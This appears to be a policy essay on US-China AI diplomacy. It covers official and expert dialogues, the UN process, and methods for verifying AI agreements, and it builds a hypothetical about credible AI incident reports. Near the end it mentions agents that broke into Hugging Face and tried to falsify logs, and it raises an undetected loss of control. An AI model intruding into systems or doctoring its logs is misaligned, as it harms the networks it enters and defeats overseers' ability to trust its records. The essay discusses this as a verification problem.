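| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

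Both countries signed only three of the seven texts, although none was legally binding. China refused to sign the military blueprint less than two months after it suspended nuclear arms talks over Taiwan. That dispute may not explain the refusal, because China had also not signed the ministers' statement in May, before the suspension. In February 2026 both governments signed the general declaration in New Delhi but refused to sign the military one. Whether both sign seems to depend more on a text's subject than on the state of their relations at the time.

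### The safety institutes

After the Bletchley summit, several governments created institutes to test advanced models. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The United States had not invited China, so a US-China crisis could not interrupt the network. Its survival is therefore no evidence that US-China talks can withstand such a crisis.

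A change in governments' priorities has affected the international network of AI safety institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, cites this as a sign that governments now see safety cooperation as giving away an advantage, but a new name alone doesn't show that. The US went further in June 2025, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its new tasks included looking for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models. The US office best qualified to discuss testing with Chinese experts therefore also has to look for flaws in Chinese models. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

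Members continued joint testing through the first of these changes, with exercises in late 2024, early 2025 and mid-2025. The mid-2025 exercise tested in different languages whether AI agents leak private data or assist with fraud and cyberattacks. Engineers can do this work under almost any name, as long as their governments still fund it and companies still give them access.

CAISI also has little power to turn its findings into policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the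 US and China, the people who know how to test models are often not the officials with authority.

At the Paris summit, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. If Chinese and foreign testers develop different methods, American and Chinese officials may later disagree about whether a model is dangerous, even when both are sincere.

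### The United Nations

The UN has opened its AI talks to every country but has struggled to engage the United States. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states as well as companies, scientists and campaigners. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

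China's representative, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides. Both positions suited their governments' interests, because a country that leads in AI has the most to lose from global rules and one that is behind can gain other countries' goodwill by calling for them.

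The two governments repeated the argument at the Security Council on 23 September. According to the Russian outlet CNews, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, rejected global governance of AI and wanted each country to keep control of its own policy. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system based on consensus and accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological superiority. Two days later Washington announced its AI dialogue with Beijing, so the disagreement over a UN system did not stop the two governments from agreeing to bilateral talks.

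China is also building an organisation it can lead. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as mostly for show. They also questioned what Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains, had to offer. Several worried that the two groups would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between blocs.

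The UN process has further weaknesses. Before the July meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity as their first priority, while most other participants put safety first. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The panel's figures suggest that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, so rules that neither country accepted would leave out about 90 percent of it. The panel could still be useful to both countries if its findings give their officials a shared starting point. This may be easier because its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies.

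### Experts who kept meeting

The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how it continued through two American administrations, the pandemic, and the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the Chinese balloon. In the summer of 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose arguments for AI cooperation are discussed earlier, shared a stage in Geneva with her American counterpart, David Edelman.

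Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes its methods in unusual detail. The Chinese experts had wanted to agree on broad principles, so the Americans proposed a role-play in which a faulty algorithm causes one imaginary country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The participants realised that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the country could show how it had tested the weapon. They then worked on standards for testing and for investigating accidents. At one session a Chinese official suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a 75 percent safety level would be enough, which shocked the Americans.

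The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, a few months after the height of the trade war. Participants include Andrew Yao from China and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada. The Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and fund research on verification. Because the participants come from many countries, IDAIS depends less on relations between Washington and Beijing than a bilateral dialogue does.

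Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Experts therefore have many opportunities to meet, but the count does not measure how often each group meets or whether governments listen. It also includes dialogues with Western countries other than the United States, and Concordia has an interest because it organises such exchanges. Some broader dialogues also cover AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in late October 2025, and its *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists semiconductors among the topics. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that AI was also on the agenda of an August 2026 Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing,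 with government agencies on the Chinese side.

### What kept them going

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman says the dialogue with Tsinghua has rested on mutual interest rather than trust. Both sides fear that AI could lead them into a war neither wants. But that fear did not keep official talks going, so it cannot fully explain why the Tsinghua dialogue has lasted.

Unofficial dialogues benefit from deniability because, as Edelman notes, governments can take up the experts' ideas or disown them. Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that co-organises an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security, argues that when relations deteriorate, officials take a political risk by meeting, even on subjects unrelated to the quarrel. A professor who meets a foreign colleague takes less of a risk. Such a meeting is also too obscure to be worth cancelling in protest,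 as the medical and mapping visits of 1996 were.

Venue and funding also matter. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in neutral countries and relied on two private foundations, so neither government could end the dialogue by cutting its funding. The sums are small by government standards. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue and €115,000 for a US-China session on AI and biological risks.

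An older dialogue on nuclear weapons was damaged more by a loss of public funding than by any political crisis. Between 2004 and 2019, American and Chinese experts met 22 times in Beijing and Hawaii, joined by officials and military officers acting in a private capacity. CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls these meetings "essentially the only game in town", because there were very few official ones. They survived at least two Chinese suspensions of military contacts over arms sales to Taiwan. The dialogue stalled after the Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019, according to The Express Tribune, and resumed only in March 2024.

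These cases probably make unofficial dialogues look more durable than they are. Organisers publicise the ones that last, and nobody records the groups that met once and gave up. Outsiders also lack a full list of the Brookings meetings, so they cannot count missed rounds as they can for the official defence talks. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings meetings, admits that some seemed to make no progress.

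### Did experts produce the nuclear pledge?

The strongest claim of influence concerns Biden and Xi's pledge in Lima in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. At a public event two months later, a speaker at Brookings (2025) said participants in the Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on this principle and was "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed it.

The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control that the two governments launched in 2024, which would have been an obvious place to prepare such a statement. Washington had already made the pledge in 2022, so American experts did not need to persuade it. Beijing was the side that changed its position, since China first made the statement in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

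The claim therefore depends on whether the Chinese participants took the principle home and persuaded others there. They had the connections to do so, since Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the Tsinghua centre. Good evidence would be a memo from the centre to a ministry, or an official's account of reading one, but none has become public. The dialogue may well have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but nobody has shown that it produced the pledge. The speaker at Brookings stopped short of claiming that it did. Edelman says participants in a Track 2 dialogue can never claim more access than those in an official one.

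An American participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop anonymously that Biden and Xi would probably not have put AI on the agenda of their 2023 summit without unofficial dialogues, because officials needed time to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, but the release of ChatGPT a year earlier or China's recent attendance at Bletchley could also have put AI on the agenda.

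The evidence that experts' work reached officials is stronger than the evidence that it changed policy. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to brief them afterwards. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024, which any negotiator can use. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who are both active in US-China exchanges, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was written for governments.

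### What limits unofficial talks

The talks depend on experts being able to travel to meet each other. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Experts can avoid the American visa problem by meeting in third countries, but this would not help if China ordered its experts to stay at home.

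Participants also take legal risks. American export rules can treat a technical conversation with a foreign citizen as an export, and China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security. Organisers can reduce these risks by choosing topics carefully. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that discussing AI risks might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal what one side's models can do.

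Sanctions can divide scientists who have no part in diplomacy, which leaves fewer researchers who know someone on the other side. *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, an article in the digital currency outlet CoinGeek, reports that Chinese scientific bodies shunned the 2026 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI research. The organisers had said that US sanctions prevented them from accepting papers or reviews from certain Chinese scholars. Sixteen Chinese societies then launched their own AI governance initiative.

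Unofficial talks do not bind governments, even when they go well. Reuters' *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China* (2024) reported that when the nuclear dialogue resumed in March 2024, Chinese delegates told the Americans that Beijing would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. The State Department replied that such talks could not replace official ones, which Beijing suspended in July 2024. The delegates may have been sincere, but Washington could not hold the Chinese government to their assurance.

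Governments also influence the participants. The American participant in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, and welcomed it because their report would get the message to Beijing faster. Such reporting helps when a participant wants to send a message, but it also gives both sides a reason to repeat official positions instead of exploring new ones.

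### Hosts and mediators

Switzerland has hosted more of these contacts than any other neutral country. Geneva hosted the first official US-China meeting on AI and the UN Dialogue, and it is due to host the next world summit in 2027. Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, recalls that Reagan and Gorbachev first met there in 1985, before they trusted each other. But their governments had already reopened arms talks that March, so Geneva was a convenient place to meet but probably didn't motivate the meeting.

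A good venue also cannot make up for poor preparation. Hass calls the official 2024 meeting in Geneva "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. A mediator might have helped by asking each government what it wanted and drafting an agenda both could accept.

Singapore has come closer to this role among scientists. It belongs to the network of testing institutes and has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who helped write the "Singapore Consensus", a list of shared priorities for safety research. The organisers also managed the drafting. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that Singapore could act as a bridge on AI, as it has on cybersecurity, though he thinks this may be harder now. Research priorities are also much easier to agree on than restrictions on governments.

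Private mediators have worked on AI too. The Shaikh Group, best known for its work on conflicts in the Middle East, convened meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 where staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts from Tsinghua and other institutions. The group chose a subject and brought together people who might not otherwise have met, and officials in Washington and Beijing knew about the meetings. This kind of facilitation goes beyond hosting but stops short of proposing terms to governments.

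No third party is publicly known to have mediated between the American and Chinese governments on AI, whether by carrying offers between them or drafting a compromise. It may have happened in secret, since mediators usually promise confidentiality. There has been little need for it, because the two governments can speak directly through their trade negotiators. A mediator would be most useful if that channel closed, but would have to earn both governments' trust before then.

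## Verification: what can be checked when relations worsen

Once officials stop answering each other, each government knows only what it can find out for itself. Each hostile incident then weakens a promise that rests only on trust, as in Kydd and Walter's model. A promise that each side can check may hold, and Fortna found that ceasefires with strong provisions lasted longer. But many of the checks that researchers propose for AI depend on the other side's cooperation, so they would not help during a rupture.

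### The transparency-security trade-off

States rarely agree to limit weapons, although limits would save them a great deal of money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete because the inspections that could prove compliance also reveal other information. An agreement works only if inspectors learn enough to detect cheating, but not so much that their side would gain by using the information to attack or to build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

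Their model expresses the first condition as an inequality. In a simplified form that ignores the discounting of future payoffs, a government will keep an agreement if

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the agreement that the cheater would lose, *G* is the gain from success compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the programme.

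Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If success would bring a gain of 60, the other side needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the programme. If it would bring 90, the other side needs at least 78 percent. Suppose also that inspectors and satellites together would detect cheating 80 percent of the time, and satellites alone 50 percent. An agreement would then hold in either case while inspectors are in place, but if a crisis sends them home, it would hold only where the gain is 60. An agreement is therefore more likely to survive a rupture if cheating on it would gain little. Fast progress in AI could make agreements less likely to survive by raising both the chance that a secret project succeeds and the advantage it brings.

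Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the years between the world wars and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two sides signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after agreeing to more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

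Hostility makes the trade-off worse, as it did in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting it would have helped anyone planning a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this misreading contributed to the 2003 war. If China or the United States refused to open a data centre during a crisis, that would also be weak evidence of cheating.

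The theory's main weakness is that governments can cite secrecy when they dislike a treaty for other reasons. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s after deciding that their military's objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting the country. The severity of the trade-off thus depends partly on who assesses it. Better technology does not always ease the trade-off because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, information that confirms compliance can also give the observer a military advantage.

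### Where AI falls

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much easier to regulate than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 technologies and explain the difference by two factors. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

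| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that states checked through intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could expose other secrets. Any difference between a military AI system and a civilian one may lie deep in the code, and an inspector who read the code might learn about other weapons or commercial products. The one agreement they found in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

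The two studies share an author but explain one Cold War episode differently. The superpowers could not agree to freeze missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had changed. Civilian rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites, while military ones had moved into silos, so American analysts could tell them apart. If the second explanation is right, better satellites alone won't make AI easier to regulate, because training a model for a weapon may look exactly like training one for an office assistant.

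I think the "dead zone" fits some AI agreements better than others. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell military uses from civilian ones, but a ceiling on the size of all training runs would not. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Cheating would have been easy to see, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A ceiling on training would have the same drawback on a smaller scale.

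Almost any rule that requires inspection works poorly for AI, because one data centre may serve a bank, a research laboratory and a defence ministry, and an inspector checking one customer's work might see another's. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. Other governments can often observe an action without access to the system behind it, though the action may already have caused harm by then.

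### What the proposed methods could detect

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an agreement on large AI projects would require three kinds of checks. Each side would need to know that the other was describing its declared work accurately, was doing no undeclared work in its known data centres, and had no hidden data centres.

**Satellites and power readings** can help with the third. They reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). At a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a site of that size could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The European Union presumes that general-purpose models trained with more operations than that pose systemic risk, although the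 largest recent training runs have used far more.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI, a research organisation working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but a government could still hide a few thousand chips in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous training came to need fewer chips.

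Power use is also a crude signal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by readiness and finds that governments could already use power data to spot large computing sites. But the data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often using it this way would raise false alarms.

**Chip tracking** may be more promising than searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, while only a few companies make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracking chips after sale through video inspections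 of data centres and short-notice requests that a customer return a randomly chosen chip. Suppliers have some experience with video inspections. Random returns are new but could use existing technology.

Washington could track chips sold to China more easily than Beijing could track those sold to American companies, because Washington has more influence over the main suppliers. But chips that China makes for itself would go untracked unless Beijing let outsiders monitor its factories.

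**On-chip records** could show where a chip is and how much it has computed. To check location, several servers send a signal to the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake its location. Counting computations securely is further off. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers built the counters to find faults, not to withstand tampering by a government.

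Some designs would make each chip stop working unless it periodically received a new licence. This would still restrain a government that had left an agreement. But it would give whoever issued the licences power over the other country's data centres, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept.

**External recorders** attach to existing equipment and measure its power use or copy the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without needing a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to determine from the recording whether the work was permitted. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both on-chip and external devices until research on these devices has advanced considerably.

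Inspections of declared data centres could begin at once. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by visiting only the largest clusters and examining a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it makes inspection easier, and any undeclared site discovered later is evidence of a breach.

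**Interviews and whistleblowers** need no new technology either and could reveal almost any kind of cheating. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Governments cannot count on someone coming forward. Iraq hid much of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

### What would survive a rupture

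The table ranks the methods by how much they would still reveal after one government stopped cooperating. The last column is my assessment, based on what each method requires.

| Method | Readiness | Consent needed | After a rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and heat readings | In use; may miss small sites | None | Continue |
| Spying and intercepted messages | In use; results uncertain | None | Continue, but discovery could cause a new crisis |
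| Chip tracking | Partly in use | Manufacturers and their governments; customers for later checks | New sales stay visible; the location of older chips becomes uncertain |
| Whistleblowers | Ready; results uncertain | The state concerned, for legal protection | Only leaks and defections |
| On-chip records and external recorders | Years of research needed | Installation and access to the data | Devices may keep recording, but the owner can withhold the results |
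| Declarations | Ready | Every update | Old lists gradually lose their value |
| Inspections and interviews | Ready | Every visit | Stop |

The methods that remain available when relations worsen can show that a large data centre exists, but rarely what its chips are doing. Negotiators who expect relations to break down could therefore limit something visible from outside, such as the number or size of the largest sites. Such a limit would also restrict harmless work, and it would not cover dangerous work at small sites.

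Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six main layers of verification, partly because a state may be able to gather it alone. But spying can itself worsen relations, as American spying on Soviet missiles did when it led to the U-2 crisis. An operation to confirm compliance would look like any other intrusion to the country being spied on, whether China or the United States. The evidence is also hard to show to anyone else, because publishing it may expose the source.

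### New START after the inspectors left

The United States and Russia have already had such a rupture. New START, which they signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The two governments also exchanged data about their forces and told each other when they moved weapons.

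The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In February 2023 it suspended what *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, calls the treaty's "transparency process". President Vladimir Putin argued that it was absurd to admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine to attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers. Whatever his other motives, his argument shows how a crisis can sharpen the trade-off between transparency and security, because the same information about a bomber base became more dangerous to reveal once the base was under attack.

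The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in response. Russia said it would respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired in February 2026.

Between the suspension and the expiry, the two governments had to rely on national technical means, the observation tools that need no permission. Satellites could still show new silos, submarines in port and bombers on their airfields, but not how many warheads each missile carried, which inspectors had been able to count. If either side had loaded extra warheads onto existing missiles, the other might not have known. The risk grew as the last inspection reports and data exchanges became older.

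Satellites would have the same difficulty with AI, because they can see a data centre, as they can a silo, but not the work inside. AI inspection data would also go out of date faster. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training run a year after the last inspection would use about four times as much computing power as the largest one the inspectors could have seen.

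Russia said it would still notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement separate from New START. These notices reduce the danger that either side will mistake a test for an attack. They require no inspectors and reveal little that early-warning satellites would not detect. On AI, Washington and Beijing might manage something closer to these notices than to New START's inspections.

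### Research that rivals could share

Many of the tools do not exist yet, and both governments would have more reason to trust a tool they had built together. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety research by how much joint work in each would expose rivals to the dangers described earlier.

They judged verification and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure or model evaluation. Verification ranks well because it mostly confirms claims already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not reveal how to train a better model. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities often look for ways to draw out its best performance, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models. Shared infrastructure could be used to train harmful systems as well as to run safety experiments.

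One precedent is the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to Bucknall and colleagues, such cooperation helped arms control negotiations progress.

Verification research has risks too. Work on chips may require detailed knowledge of a company's hardware, and a dishonest partner could plant a hidden flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Public development would also protect the work from a political shock, because both countries could keep using published designs after their researchers stopped meeting.

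The ranking is a judgement by researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution as an employer. It compares risks but does not estimate benefits. It also covers only the research, and two countries that could safely design an inspection camera together might still refuse to let each other install one.

### Is verification premature?

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed mainly to talk, so there is little to verify. Demanding inspections could also feed Chinese suspicions of espionage. Nobody knows which limits a future agreement would contain, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it remains hard to find technical rules that would make AI safer. Engineers could therefore spend years developing tools that measure the wrong thing.

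I find this objection convincing against inspections now, but not against research. If secure chip features take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and spread, governments that wait for an agreement before starting may lack the tools to verify it. Ansari adds that chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime, which would make hardware controls harder to introduce. Some of the research, such as finding a way to prove that nobody has altered a data centre's records, would be useful under almost any rule.

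The agreed channel for AI incidents needs much less verification than a limit on training. It covers behaviour without limiting either side's capabilities, which is the approach Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. The 1963 hotline also worked without inspectors. But a government that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it.

### What would make an incident report credible

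Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company disrupts an American power supplier, and Beijing reports it as an accident. Before the report, Washington thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Beijing would promptly report a real accident 80 percent of the time, and would disguise an attack as an accident 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise Washington's belief in an accident to 80 percent. If Beijing would disguise an attack 60 percent of the time, the report should raise it to only 57 percent. A report is therefore more credible if an attacker would find it hard to imitate. The same is true when an American agent causes damage in China.

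The receiving government can do part of the checking at home. A useful report would include when the agent acted, which network addresses it used and which files it changed. The power supplier could compare these details with its own records without anyone visiting a Chinese laboratory. An attacker could also supply accurate details, but doing so would help the victim find and remove the intrusion. An offer to shut down the agent immediately, in a way the victim could observe, would be even harder to reconcile with an attack.

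The company's own records would be more credible if it could prove that nobody had rewritten them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so the company would need to keep a copy that its agents could not reach. It could also deposit a daily fingerprint of the logs with a neutral holder. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. After an incident, the company could release the relevant pages, and the other government could check them against the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had changed the logs after the deposit, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

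The experts who role-played a weapons failure in Thailand realised that testing records from before the accident would also help. Regular exchanges of reports on minor incidents would help too, because each government would learn what an ordinary report from the other looked like and how often such reports proved accurate. If the first report came during a crisis, the government receiving it would have no earlier ones to compare it with.

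Incident reports involve the transparency-security trade-off on a smaller scale. Explaining how an agent entered a network may reveal a flaw that the receiving government could exploit elsewhere, or show what an unreleased model can do. Bucknall and colleagues include incident standards among the shared protocols that rivals could develop at fairly low risk, and say these standards would have to specify what information to share and with whom. The first message could contain only what the victim needs to stop the damage, and technical staff could negotiate the rest later.

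None of this helps if a government decides not to report an incident. When an agent enters a foreign network, the victim may notice, so a government that stays silent risks exposure. But a loss of control inside a company's own data centre may leave no trace that a satellite or a foreign company could detect. The other government would then depend on a leak, a spy or a voluntary warning, and it would have the least reason to expect a warning during a crisis.
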